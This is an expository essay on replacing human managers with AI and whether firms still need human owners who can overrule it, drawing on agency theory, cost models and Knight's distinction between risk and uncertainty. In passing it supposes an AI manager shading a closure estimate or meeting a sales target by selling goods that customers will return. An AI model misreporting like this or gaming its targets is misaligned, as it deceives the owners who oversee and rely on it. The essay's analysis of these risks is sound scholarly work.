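# Replacing Human Managers with AI, and Whether Firms Still Need Human Principals

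## Managers, owners and the decisions each makes

AI management is the use of artificial intelligence systems to do work that human managers used to do, such as setting prices, ordering stock, drawing up staff rotas, choosing whom to hire and, in some cases, running a whole business. Firms have a reason to try it wherever a system costs less than a manager and does the job well enough, so one question is when both conditions hold. A second question is whether AI could also make the decisions that normally belong to a firm's owners, or to a board acting for them, or whether those decisions need a human who directs the system and can overrule it. Owners and boards decide what profit the firm should seek, who gets it, how much money the firm may commit and whether it stays in business.

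Some people would let machines manage wherever they are cheaper and good enough, and others go further and expect to see firms with no human in charge. Critics of these views think owners must keep the final judgment, or want a human who is answerable for the firm and able to stop it. All of them rely on ideas that economists developed for hired human managers.

### An owner, a manager and a shop

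The owner of a hypothetical small shop has put her savings into it but has no time to run it, so she hires a manager for 60,000 dollars a year. Economists call her the principal, meaning the person on whose behalf someone else acts and who can instruct, overrule and dismiss that person. They call the manager the agent. (Software companies also use "agent" for a program that takes actions by itself, for which "AI agent" is a clearer name.) He is a manager because he directs the shop's people and resources from day to day, with authority she gave him.

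The manager earns a fixed salary, while the owner's income depends on how the shop does. Suppose the shop takes in $400,000 in a year and owes $375,000 to suppliers, the landlord and the staff, including the manager's $60,000 salary. The owner keeps the remaining $25,000. If takings fall to $360,000 the next year and the bills stay the same, she loses $15,000, while the manager still gets his $60,000. The owner is the residual claimant, meaning she keeps whatever remains after the firm has met its contracts and bears the loss if there is a shortfall. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue in *Separation of Ownership and Control* that it is cheaper to put most of the uncertainty on one group. The landlord and the suppliers are owed fixed sums, so they have less need to watch how the shop is doing or renegotiate each time its fortunes change.

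Under this arrangement, the manager makes decisions with somebody else's savings. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors, as managers of "other people's money", would never watch over it as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) open *Theory of the Firm* with his complaint and generalize it. When a principal engages an agent and gives him some authority to decide, and both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. This creates three costs. The first is the principal's spending on monitoring, which Jensen and Meckling define to include budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as watching. The second is bonding, which is anything the agent spends to reassure her, such as the price of insurance against his own mistakes. The third is the residual loss, the gap that remains between what he does and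 what would have served her best, because closing it completely would cost more than it saved.

### The four steps of a decision

Fama and Jensen split a decision into four steps. Suppose the manager thinks the shop should sell garden tools.

- **Initiation:** he proposes spending 8,000 dollars on a first order.
- **Ratification:** the owner approves the proposal, or turns it down.
- **Implementation:** he places the order and fills the shelves.
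- **Monitoring:** at the end of the season she looks at the sales and settles his bonus accordingly.

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", because the same person usually proposes a decision and carries it out. Ratification and monitoring make up "decision control".

Fama and Jensen's main claim is that different people hold these two functions whenever those managing the decisions do not bear much of the gain or loss. A manager who both proposes and approves can spend the owner's money on whatever suits him, so an organisation that allows this is at a disadvantage against one that does not. Where one person does hold both functions, they expect that person to own the business too, as is the case in many small firms. One or two people hold the knowledge needed to run a corner shop, which is hard to pass on, and an owner who runs the shop herself needs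 no system to check on her. But she is in charge because she had money and was willing to risk it, which does not guarantee skill, and with all her savings in one business she may refuse a risky investment that would have lowered its costs.

A shop with a hired manager is between the owner-run business and the large company. One person bears the risk and another manages, so control can be "direct and simple," in Fama and Jensen's words. The owner approves the important decisions herself, checks the results and sets the manager's pay. A large company's thousands of shareholders cannot do that, so they give the job to a board of directors that can hire, dismiss and pay the top managers.

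Fama and Jensen support the theory by showing that large companies, big professional partnerships, mutual funds and insurers, and nonprofits all separate management from control. Small nonprofits are the most telling case because, if knowledge were the only consideration, it would be more efficient for one person to do both. The comparison is good evidence of a pattern, but it does not measure how much money the separation saves, which a firm would want to know before changing it.

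### Formal and real authority

An owner can have the right to approve every decision and still control few of them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a principal and an agent each put effort into learning what the possible projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. If only he succeeds, he recommends his own favourite, which on average brings her a fraction α of B, and she accepts it because a project chosen without information could be much worse. Before accounting for her own effort, her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB. The agent has real authority in the second case, which has probability (1 − E)e. If the shop's owner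 learns enough to decide one question in five and the manager nine in ten, the manager effectively decides 72% of the time, although the owner could always overrule him. The figure is higher when the owner is busier or the decision more urgent. She could lower it by investigating more, but in the model an agent who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects.

### Profit, spending and continuation

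Three of a firm's decisions matter most to whether it needs human principals. In the small shop, the owner makes all three. Some economists call this her original judgment, and use "derived judgment" for what a delegate exercises within authority she can withdraw. In an ordinary company, several layers of people share these decisions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out the usual division in its *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015, revised 2023). Shareholders elect and remove the board, vote on a few fundamental matters and otherwise stay out of management. The law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, is similar. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the business or directs those who do, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally dismiss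 the directors without giving a reason.

The profit decision is the choice of what the firm aims at and who receives the profit or bears the loss. Shareholders have a right to share in the profits, and in some countries they vote on how much to pay out. The board sets the strategy and the performance targets. In Delaware the directors also declare the dividend, which under the Delaware Code must come out of the company's surplus or, if it has none, out of recent net profits. They may instead keep money as a reserve. The chief executive proposes the plan and tries to meet the targets. The manager of a single store is usually given a sales target and perhaps a bonus for meeting it.

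A spending decision sets how much of the owners' money the firm may commit and to what. The OECD says boards should review annual budgets and oversee major capital spending and acquisitions, while shareholders have a say over the creation of new shares. The chief executive divides up the money within the budget, and a store manager typically orders stock up to a set limit. These limits vary a great deal. For *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen collected data from almost 4,000 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia on how far headquarters left investment, hiring, production and sales decisions to local plant managers. Firms with headquarters in regions where people trust one another more were significantly more likely to delegate. So how much a manager may spend without approval depends on more than the size of the business and its technology.

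The continuation decision is whether to keep, replace or end a business, a contract or a manager's employment. Who makes it depends on what is ending. A store manager may be able to drop a supplier. The chief executive ordinarily decides whether to close a store, or the board does if the store is a large part of the company. The board replaces the chief executive. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* provisions, dissolving the company requires a resolution by a majority of the whole board, followed by the approval of holders of a majority of the voting stock. Stockholders can dissolve the company without the board if all who can vote consent in writing, but the board has no equivalent power to act alone. Selling all or nearly all of the assets generally requires the same two approvals, presumably because it effectively ends the business.

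Companies often depart from this formal division in practice. Aghion and Tirole remark that shareholders often have limited control over the board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives frequently rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals. Any comparison with an AI system should start from how companies actually work, with the people who have the right to decide already approving many proposals they have not examined.

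### What counts as an AI manager

An AI manager is a system that makes decisions and instructs people to carry them out. For example, it might set a price that a shop assistant puts on the label, or write the rota that staff work to. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, treat AI mainly as an "oracle", which offers information and recommendations but leaves every decision to its human users. The oracle in their model can make a chief executive better at solving problems and can also solve some problems by itself, but in both roles it only advises. A manager goes further, because its solutions become other people's instructions. Many firms were still some way from using AI like this in 2025. In a survey that year, cited by Ferreira and Li, 54% of respondents at the most advanced adopters were pursuing uses in which AI both decides and implements.

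Owners give managers discretion to deal with what nobody listed in advance, which a fixed rule cannot do. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of a buyer ordered to purchase raw materials at a set price, who misses the saving when the market falls. Telling the buyer to find the lowest price helps only a little, because the cheapest supplier may deliver poor materials or be heading for trouble with its workers or regulators. Fagan argues that discretion is worth less where someone can compute the right answer, and that owners might then leave even the monitoring to machines. That is a much bigger step than hiring an AI manager. In Fama and Jensen's terms, a system that proposes and carries out decisions takes over decision management. If it also approves them and checks the results, the owner has given up decision control as well.

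The line between advising and managing is less clear in practice than the definition suggests. If an owner accepts every recommendation an AI adviser makes, the AI is in effect managing. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI, and argues that a system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while a human manager still approves every decision.

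### Closing the shop

Suppose now that the shop has had a bad year. (These figures are also invented.) Keeping it open would cost the owner another 50,000 dollars, including the manager's salary. There is a 30% chance that trade then recovers and the shop is worth 120,000 dollars; otherwise it is worth nothing. The expected value of keeping it open is 0.3 × 120,000 − 50,000, or minus 14,000 dollars. If she closes now, she gets 20,000 dollars from the stock and fittings. Closing is better by 34,000 dollars, so she closes. For an owner who cares only about expected value, staying open would make sense only if the chance of recovery were above about 58%.

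The manager would rather the owner kept the shop open, because his salary of 60,000 depends on it and none of the 50,000 is his. Unless he can easily get an equally good job, he would want this even if the chance of recovery were 5% rather than 30%.

She has the formal authority, but his preference can still affect her decision because the 30% estimate quite possibly came from him, as he is the one who talks to the customers. If he tells her 60%, the expected value of going on becomes 22,000 dollars, slightly more than she would get by closing, and she keeps the shop open. He could give her that figure without lying if he read a few good weeks too hopefully. She can pay an outsider to check his estimate, or promise him severance pay, which could leave both of them better off if it covers what he would lose and comes to less than the 34,000 dollars she gains by closing. Either way, she is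 paying to deal with a conflict that would not exist if she ran the shop herself.

Replacing the manager with an AI system removes the obvious motive for shading the estimate, since the system has no salary to lose and no career to protect. Jensen and Meckling's argument starts from two parties who each pursue their own interests, and it is not clear that software is such a party. But the system also bears none of the loss, and Fama and Jensen expect someone else to hold decision control when that is true of a manager. The owner also has to give the system an objective. If she tells it to increase sales, her instruction may tilt its answer towards keeping the shop open, because a closed shop has no sales. The company that supplies the system may also have a financial interest in keeping the shop open, if it charges a monthly fee that ends when the shop closes.

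Some evidence suggests that an AI system can be biased even with no pay at stake. Park compared versions of one AI model before and after alignment, the training through which a vendor fits a model to values such as safety and honesty. In invented business scenarios, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it good reason to, and it ranked the firm's stakeholders differently. A firm that buys such a system can reword its instructions but cannot undo the training. The bias could favour keeping a losing shop open, but it could as easily favour closing it or make no difference to the decision. The owner cannot learn from theory alone whether an AI manager would report the 30% to her accurately.

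## The view that machines should manage wherever they are cheaper and good enough

Some people think owners should choose managers the way they usually choose suppliers and premises, by asking what will do the job at the lowest cost. On this view, an owner who keeps a human manager is paying extra for nothing if a system can set the prices and write the rotas for less, after allowing for the mistakes each is likely to make.

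This idea is almost as old as business computing. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a paper from the American research institute RAND, describes computers moving from repetitive clerical work into routine engineering design and easily quantified decisions. As programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on "the economic and other consequences of the change".

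Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who also studied how organisations make decisions, developed the argument in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) quotes the essay at length and assesses it. Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation, including management. But he added that being able to build such machines "says nothing of how we shall use them", which would depend on economics.

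### Comparative advantage

Simon relied on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which says that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. In one of Simon's examples, a computer does an executive's work just as well but faster, making investment decisions a hundred times faster and handling employees' grievances ten times faster. Simon expected the firm to give the computer the investment decisions and leave the grievances to executives.

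Suppose an executive can make one investment decision or settle one grievance in an hour, and a computer can make 100 decisions or settle ten grievances in the same time. If the computer spends an hour on ten grievances, the firm gives up 100 investment decisions. The executive needs ten hours to settle them but gives up only ten decisions, so the firm gets more done if the executive handles the grievances.

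This reasoning assumes that computer time is scarce, so it depends on the price of that time. Suppose the executive costs $100 an hour and the computer $2,000 (both invented figures). An investment decision costs $20 by computer and $100 by executive, while a grievance costs $200 by computer and $100 by executive. The firm therefore gives investment decisions to the computer and grievances to the executive, as Simon expected. If the price of the computer falls to $500 an hour, settling a grievance by computer costs $50, and the firm uses the computer for both jobs unless the executive accepts less than $50 an hour. Comparative advantage implies that the executive is worth employing at some wage, but that wage may be too low for any executive to accept.

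### Which of Simon's predictions held

Langlois thinks the essay's predictions about work held up remarkably well, unlike some of Simon's more famous ones about artificial intelligence. Simon expected machines to take over repetitive and well-defined tasks, while people moved into maintenance, design and personal services. He also expected firms to need less supervision of workers. Langlois reads this as an early description of the service economy. Simon was also right that eyes, hands and legs would be hard to replace. More than forty years later, machines were still far from matching human perception and movement.

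Simon was much less accurate about timing. He expected computers to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade, but in 2002 Langlois would say only that this "may or may not have happened yet", depending on what counts as duplicating.

Langlois argued that people kept the less predictable work because they are better than machines at dealing with possibilities nobody listed beforehand. Machines cope well with variety when someone can list the possibilities, as when a customer picks the parts of a computer from a menu. He also argued that building machines that do a narrow range of things very well would still make economic sense even if researchers learned to build other kinds. That argument is less convincing now. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, point out that AI can handle highly non-routine tasks once reserved for skilled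 workers with sophisticated knowledge.

Another of Simon's points strengthens the case for AI managers. He thought one could cope with an unpredictable environment either by building something flexible or by making the environment simpler. Langlois gives the example of the American railways. Explorers had crossed rough country on foot, but the railway companies laid tracks so that a fast, inflexible machine could cross it. A chain that wants AI managers could likewise give all its shops the same layout, suppliers and product list, so that running one takes less improvisation and an AI system is more likely to be good enough.

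### The Human-AI Substitution Principle

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) turn this idea into a mathematical model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*. A firm has a task that several people and AI systems could do, and it wants the lowest cost, counting risk as a cost.

In the model, a front-line worker costs

M + ½ · s · D · μ

where M is basic pay, μ is the worker's skill, s is the price of extra skill and D is the number of layers of management. A manager who is k levels above the front line costs a typical front-line worker's pay multiplied by (1 + rD)^k, where r sets how fast pay rises. So if a front-line worker costs $40,000 and r is 0.1, the top manager of a firm with two layers costs 40,000 × 1.2², or $57,600. With three layers the figure is 40,000 × 1.3³, or $87,880. Banerjee and colleagues chose this formula to capture the high pay of senior managers, and much of what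 they conclude about hierarchies depends on it.

An AI system doing front-line work costs

T/n + m + ½ · s′ · D · μ′

where T is the cost of developing the system, expressed as a yearly amount, n is the number of places that use it, and m is the cost of running it in each place. The last term is the extra cost of a more capable system. AI managers also cost more at higher levels, at a rate r′. Banerjee and colleagues assume that capability costs no more to add than human skill (s′ ≤ s) and that AI costs rise no faster with level than human ones (r′ ≤ r). They support the second assumption with research on earlier information technology, and leave open whether it is true of any particular firm.

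Each person or system then carries a charge for risk. The charge is λR, where R measures what might go wrong and λ is how much the firm minds. For people, R covers errors of judgment, absence and resignations. For AI it is a weighted sum of three risks:

- **Reliability:** the system makes errors or behaves erratically when conditions change, for example by ordering far too much milk in a heatwave.
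- **Compliance:** the firm breaks a law or regulation, perhaps because the system wrote a rota without the required breaks.
- **Reputation:** customers or staff lose trust in the firm.

The weights differ between industries. Compliance may matter most in healthcare, and reputation in customer service.

Now let C and R be a person's cost and risk, and C′ and R′ those of an AI system. If the firm moves a fraction δ of the task from the person to the system, its total cost changes by

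δ × [(C′ + λR′) − (C + λR)]

The firm therefore saves money exactly when C′ + λR′ is less than C + λR. This is the paper's Theorem 5, the Human-AI Substitution Principle. It holds for any costs, whether or not the assumptions about s′ and r′ are true.

Whether the move saves money does not depend on the size of δ. If moving a tenth of the task saves money, moving the rest saves nine times as much again, so the cheapest candidate ends up with the whole task. A firm in the model splits a task only when two candidates tie or an outside rule requires it. For example, if the law requires people to do at least 20% of a task and AI is cheaper, people do exactly 20%.

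A manager's job consists of many tasks, however, and the cheapest candidate may differ from task to task. A firm could give stock orders to a system and disputes among staff to a person, much as Simon expected. The model does not cover cases in which a person and a system do better together on one task than either would alone, because it only adds up their costs.

### One shop and twenty

The following figures are invented. A human manager costs a shop $90,000 a year plus $10,000 in expected errors, or $100,000 altogether. An AI manager costs $12,000 a year to run. Setting it up costs the equivalent of another $60,000 a year, which the owner can share over N shops. If e is the expected yearly cost of the AI's errors in each shop, the AI is cheaper when

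12,000 + 60,000/N + e < 100,000

| Shops sharing the setup | Setup cost per shop | Cost per shop before errors | AI wins if its expected errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $72,000 | $28,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $42,000 | $58,000 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $24,000 | $76,000 |
| 20 | $3,000 | $15,000 | $85,000 |

An owner with twenty shops would save money with an AI manager whose errors cost eight times as much as a human manager's. "Good enough" can therefore mean much worse than the person it replaces, and the AI company Anthropic has similarly remarked that an AI manager need not be perfect to be adopted. The owner of a single shop has to be more demanding. She might do better by renting a system from a company that sells it to thousands of shops, but only if the company passes on the saving. She would still have to pay for some of the setup herself, such as connecting the system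 to her till and suppliers.

A small change in price can shift the whole job from a human to an AI. With one shop and expected errors of $30,000, the AI costs $102,000 and the human manager stays. If the running cost falls from $12,000 to $9,000, the AI costs $99,000 and replaces him, although it is no better at managing. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the job never returns to him if AI costs never rise and human costs do not change. Their proof leaves out the cost of switching. Severance pay alone could easily exceed a saving of $1,000 a year, so a real owner would probably wait.

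They also assume that the firm benefits equally from the task whoever does it. That is easier to accept for processing invoices than for running a shop. Suppose the human manager is so good with customers that he brings in an extra $50,000 of profit. In a single shop the AI would then be the worse choice even if it made no mistakes, and with twenty shops its errors would have to cost less than $35,000. The same assumption explains the paper's odd result that a front-line worker can become easier to replace by becoming more skilled, because skill in the model raises the worker's pay but not the value of the work.

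An owner making this comparison should also count what she spends supervising the human manager, which Jensen and Meckling treat as part of the cost of having an agent. An AI manager needs supervision too, and it is hard to say in general which needs more.

### Middle managers and flatter firms

In the model, pay rises steeply with rank, so replacing the chief executive saves the most money. It is also the hardest replacement to make, because senior jobs involve more accountability, legal risk and strategic judgment. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the saving at each level by a score for how feasible replacement is, and treat the result as an index of exposure.

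Suppose AI would save $200,000 on the chief executive, $60,000 on a middle manager and $15,000 on a front-line worker, and the feasibility scores are 0.05, 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying each saving by its score gives an index of 10,000 for the chief executive, 36,000 for the middle manager and 13,500 for the front-line worker, so the middle manager is the most exposed. If the middle manager's feasibility score were 0.2, the index would be only 12,000, and the front-line worker would be the most exposed. In general, exposure peaks in the middle if, going down the hierarchy, the gain in feasibility outweighs the fall in savings at first but not later. Banerjee and colleagues assume this pattern rather than derive it from their cost formulas.

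History gives some reason to expect this. Langlois quotes Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of computers at work, which traces many middle-management jobs to an earlier reorganisation, when firms moved the parts of executives' work that were easiest to systematise into new, lower positions. If Zuboff is right, middle managers have long done the kind of management that can be written down.

AI could also remove whole layers of management. A firm with 64 front-line workers and three layers of managers, each supervising four people, has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 managers. With two layers, each manager has to supervise eight people, and the firm needs only nine managers. Banerjee and colleagues show that AI makes the cheapest hierarchy no deeper than before if three conditions hold. Human managers must cost more as layers increase, AI must be at least as cheap as people in some management jobs, and a firm deeper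 than the best all-human one must be able to drop a layer without raising its costs. The third condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. For the hierarchy to become shallower, dropping a layer from the best all-human one must also save money once AI is available. The theorem is mainly useful for identifying what an owner should check, which in this example is whether the remaining managers could cope with eight people each.

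Some firms have been cutting management layers, but Banerjee and colleagues warn that restructuring, changes in the economy and technologies other than AI can also lead to such cuts.

### Who holds the decision rights

Banerjee and colleagues say they have no theory of how authority moves from people to machines. Their model does not determine whether an AI system has formal authority, whether a human manager keeps final responsibility, or whether decisions become more centralised. It also leaves out how managers learn what they know and how difficult problems are escalated to them. Anyone using the model has to supply the number of places using a system and the size of each risk. The results are theorems about the cheapest assignment of a task, and the paper does not test them on actual firms.

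The omission of authority matters because the same cost comparison can fit very different firms. In one, the owner approves each order the AI manager proposes, while in another the AI places orders without her approval and she checks the accounts once a year. The first arrangement takes more of her time, which she could add to the AI's cost, and presumably reduces its errors. But the model takes the AI's cost and errors as given, so she cannot use it to decide how much approval to require.

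### When computing power is scarce

A single shop can take the price of AI as given. But if firms throughout the economy make the same calculation, they affect the price of computing power and what people can earn. Ide and Talamàs model these effects.

People in their model differ in knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1, and problems vary in difficulty on the same scale. Workers solve the problems within their knowledge and take the rest to a manager, who spends some time on each. Suppose the workers have knowledge of 0.6, the manager has 0.9, and each request takes half a unit of her time. Workers can't solve 40% of their problems, so she can help five of them (5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1). Together the six people solve 4.5 problems on average, compared with 3.9 if they worked separately. Firms have managers because it is wasteful for someone who can solve hard problems to spend time on easy ones.

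In this economy, AI is an algorithm with a fixed level of knowledge, and firms rent computing power to use it as a worker or a manager. If the AI has knowledge of 0.7, one unit of computing power working alone solves 0.7 problems on average. As long as there are more problems than computing power to work on them, competition keeps the price of a unit at 0.7. People who know less than the AI are then still worth employing at a lower wage, because using the machine in their place would take it away from other work. This is comparative advantage again, with the machine's price determined within the model.

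AI therefore moves people between jobs. When its knowledge is about equal to a pre-AI worker's, it makes routine work cheap and raises demand for managers, so the most knowledgeable workers become managers. When its knowledge equals a pre-AI manager's, the least knowledgeable managers return to routine work. Total labour income rises, though some people earn less.

The result changes if computing power becomes so abundant that its price falls to zero. People then no longer do routine jobs, and those who know more than the AI specialise in the problems it cannot solve. Which case is more realistic depends on whether computing capacity grows faster than the uses people find for it.

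Neither case contradicts the rule for a single firm. In the twenty-shop example, an AI costs $55,000 per shop, including $40,000 in expected errors. The human manager's expected errors are $10,000, so he could keep the job only by accepting less than $45,000, half his present pay. He might well find other work. Ide and Talamàs give a reason to expect such work to exist while computing power is scarce, but they give this owner no reason to keep him.

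### Errors that are hard to price

The weakest part of the cost comparison is the figure for expected errors. An owner who watches an AI manager for a few months can estimate how much milk it wastes, but she will learn much less about a mistake that happens once in several hundred years of running a shop.

Suppose an AI manager might fail to act on a food recall, and that failure would cost $20 million. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 per shop per year, the expected cost is $20,000 a year for each shop, and the AI is good enough even for a single shop if it makes no other errors. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected cost is $100,000, and the AI is too expensive for a chain of any size. An owner who ran twenty shops for five years would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure at the lower rate and about a 61% chance at the higher one, so a clean record would be only weak evidence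 that the AI is good enough. It would be even weaker if the vendor updated the system during those years.

Human managers also cause rare disasters, but twenty of them are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same week, whereas twenty copies of one AI system might. Suppose each of a chain's twenty shops has a 5% chance each year of losing $200,000, and the chain has $2.5 million in reserve. If the losses are independent, the reserve runs out only if thirteen or more shops have a loss in the same year, which is so unlikely that the owner can ignore it. If all twenty shops depend on one AI system and fail together, the chain has a 5% chance each year of losing $4 million. The expected annual loss is $10,000 per shop in both cases, so an owner who looked only at that average would miss the difference. Sharing one system among more shops is what made the AI cheap, but it also increases the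 number that can fail at once.

People who favour AI managers can reply that an owner does not need to estimate a risk precisely if she can limit it. She might let the system reorder the usual goods but spend no more than $1,500 a week on anything new. If all the new purchases were worthless, she would lose $78,000 a year, which is within the $85,000 allowed for twenty shops if other errors stay small. She could also use two different systems, with ten shops on each. If both cost the same to set up, this adds only $3,000 per shop. A failure of one system would cost $2 million, which the reserve would cover. Both would fail in the same year only about once in 400 years, provided they do not share a weakness.

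These are good answers for stock and prices. They are less convincing for mistakes such as the missed recall, because a spending limit does not cap the damage. The owner could insure the shop against such mistakes, or keep a person in charge of that task while the AI does the rest. The case for AI is therefore stronger in tasks where mistakes are frequent, small and easy to see, but the objection does not show that people should do all the managing.

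Somebody also has to decide how large a reserve to keep, how much the system may spend and how much risk is acceptable. The model represents acceptable risk by λ, which the firm supplies. The cost comparison cannot determine who should choose λ, because it needs a value for λ before it can rank the candidates.

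## The view that owners must keep the final judgment

Some economists, many of them from the Austrian School, argue that a firm's owners must decide how much risk to take, what the firm is for and who runs it. They accept that an AI system might do much of a manager's other work. Their argument goes back to 1921, when the American economist Frank Knight tried to explain where profit comes from.

### Risk, uncertainty and profit

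In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Peter Klein, an economist at Baylor University, illustrates the difference with a champagne producer in *No Country for Old Probability Theorists*, published by the Mises Institute. Some bottles burst in storage, but regularly enough for the producer to calculate the cost in advance. The producer has no such rate to rely on when deciding which variety to make, or whether to go into the champagne business at all.

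Knight thought that a business without uncertainty might still have managers, but they would do routine work for a wage, because everyone would already know the right thing to do. Once people have to guess what customers will want, someone must decide what to make and how to make it. The more confident people take on this job and promise the others a fixed income. Knight thought that the promise and the control went together, because few people would guarantee the results of someone else's work without a say in it, or take orders from someone who guaranteed them nothing.

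The person who promised the fixed incomes keeps whatever remains after paying them. In the good year of the shop described earlier, that was $25,000, but only part of it is profit in Knight's sense. If the owner put in $100,000 and could have earned 5% by lending it, $5,000 is interest, and the other $20,000 is her return for deciding under uncertainty and answering for the result. In the bad year, her judgment cost her $15,000, plus the interest she gave up.

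The shop's manager makes the decisions on a fixed salary while the owner takes the risk, which seems to contradict this account. Knight replied that the owner had made the most important decision when she chose him. He wrote that what people call control "consists mainly of selecting some one else to do the 'controlling.'" A foreman judges which workers can handle a job, a superintendent judges the foreman, and so on up to the owners, who judge the person at the top. Even a chief executive with full discretion does routine work in this sense, because someone else has judged him capable and will bear the loss if he is not.

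This reasoning extends easily to an AI manager, but Knight's account of how owners choose managers does not. He thought that people judge one another's abilities mostly by intuition, much as they read emotions in a face, and seldom have much of a record to go on. An owner cannot read an AI system this way, but she can test it on thousands of past decisions, which few job applicants would agree to.

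### Original and derived judgment

Foss and Klein (2004) used Knight's idea in *Entrepreneurship and the Economic Theory of the Firm* to explain why entrepreneurs own businesses. An owner who lacks creativity can hire a creative consultant, but judgment about an untried business is harder to buy and sell. Suppose someone believes that a failing hardware shop would do well if it lent out tools and taught people to use them. If she cannot explain the idea well enough for others to value it, nobody will pay her for it, and she has to buy the shop and try the idea herself.

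Ownership also determines who decides about things nobody foresaw. A contract cannot list uses of a building that someone will discover later. The right to decide in cases the contract does not cover is called a residual right, and it belongs to the owner. If the shop's cellar turns out to be ideal for storing wine, and the manager's contract does not cover the cellar, the owner decides what to do with it.

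The owner's judgment is therefore original, while her employees exercise derived judgment. Economists in this tradition call such employees "proxy-entrepreneurs" because they can still show considerable initiative on her behalf. Foss and Klein point out that this initiative can help or harm the firm. A franchisee might discover a local taste that the whole chain can profit from, while another employee might find a new way to hide personal use of the internet. Tighter rules discourage both kinds of initiative. An AI manager could present the same problem. It might find a cheaper supplier, or a way to meet its sales target by selling to customers who will return the goods next month. In Foss and Klein's theory, the owner decides how much freedom to allow because she owns the assets.

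### Klein's argument about AI

Klein, writing for the Mises Institute, which promotes Austrian economics, applies the same distinction to agents "human or otherwise". An agent has only the authority its owner gives it, and it cannot hire or dismiss itself or change the scope of that authority. Klein adds that a language model generates each word from probabilities based on its training data and the words before it. In his view, it therefore deals with risk, not uncertainty, and can hold derived but not original judgment.

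His main example is Anton Chigurh, the killer in *No Country for Old Men*, who tosses a coin to decide whether to kill someone. Chigurh acts as if the coin decides, but he chose to toss it. An owner who leaves every decision to an AI system has also made a choice, and she remains responsible for it.

In a July 2026 lecture, *The Economics of AI*, Klein argued that an AI can carry out tasks for an entrepreneur but can never decide whether to be one. That August, he wrote in Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* that AI cannot choose the ends a firm pursues or take responsibility when nobody can know the outcome.

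The case for the owner rests on three claims: that AI cannot judge under uncertainty, that it has nothing to lose financially, and that whoever holds the residual rights is by definition the owner, however able the manager. These claims need different kinds of support, and any one could fail without the others failing.

### Can AI judge under uncertainty?

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that AI is largely backward-looking and imitative, whereas people can hold a belief that the data do not yet support and then run experiments that produce new data. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. Most recorded attempts at powered flight before 1903 had failed, so a system that learned only from that record would have had little basis for predicting success. The Wright brothers had ideas about what was going wrong and built a wind tunnel to test them.

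Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, similarly distinguishes information, which AI can collect, from knowledge that arises only when people act in a particular market. This objection is stronger against an AI that advises a shop from outside than against one that runs it. If an AI manager raises the price of coffee by 20 cents and records how many customers still buy it, it has run a small experiment and produced new data. Changing a price is far less inventive than creating the aeroplane, but most owners never invent anything like that either.

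In his version of the claim, Klein is too quick to infer what kind of problem a model faces from how the model works. The probabilities inside a language model are for the next word, not for whether a new shop will succeed. The shop's chances may be just as hard to measure for the model as for the owner. Klein notes that people dispute whether these systems can produce novelty or cope when nobody can list the possible outcomes. In the Mises Institute's *Entrepreneurship as Agreement Under Uncertainty*, he also suggests another definition, under which people face uncertainty when they cannot agree on the possible futures and their likelihoods, "regardless of what they think they are doing". By that definition, an AI system that tries to persuade a sceptical bank to back an unfamiliar business faces uncertainty, whatever calculations it makes.

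Klein (2009) acknowledges in *Short Piece on Probability Theory* that some economists doubt the distinction between risk and uncertainty. They argue that it disappears if probabilities are simply degrees of belief, as Bayesians hold. Anyone can assign a probability to a shop's success, even if no insurer would accept that number. Deciding which possibilities to consider is harder. But *Can Probability Theory Deal with Entrepreneurship?* points out that this choice is also an important part of Bayesian work, so reasoning with probabilities does not tie anyone to a fixed list of possibilities.

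The most detailed case for a limit on AI comes from Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?* They divide Knight's uncertainty into four problems, which a shop can illustrate:

- **Actor ignorance:** the owner does not know some of the facts that matter.
- **Practical indeterminism:** events could go several ways, and nothing she could find out now would settle which.
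- **Agentic novelty:** people come up with products and plans that nobody had imagined.
- **Competitive recursion:** rivals respond to her plans, she responds to theirs, and so on.

Townsend and colleagues argue that parts of these problems are computationally irreducible, which roughly means that there is no faster way to learn the result than to wait for it. If so, AI's ability to predict is of limited use to an entrepreneur.

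But if nobody can compute what will happen to a shopping street, the owner has to guess as much as the AI does. Showing that she should keep the final judgment would require evidence that people guess better than AI, and irreducibility is not such evidence.

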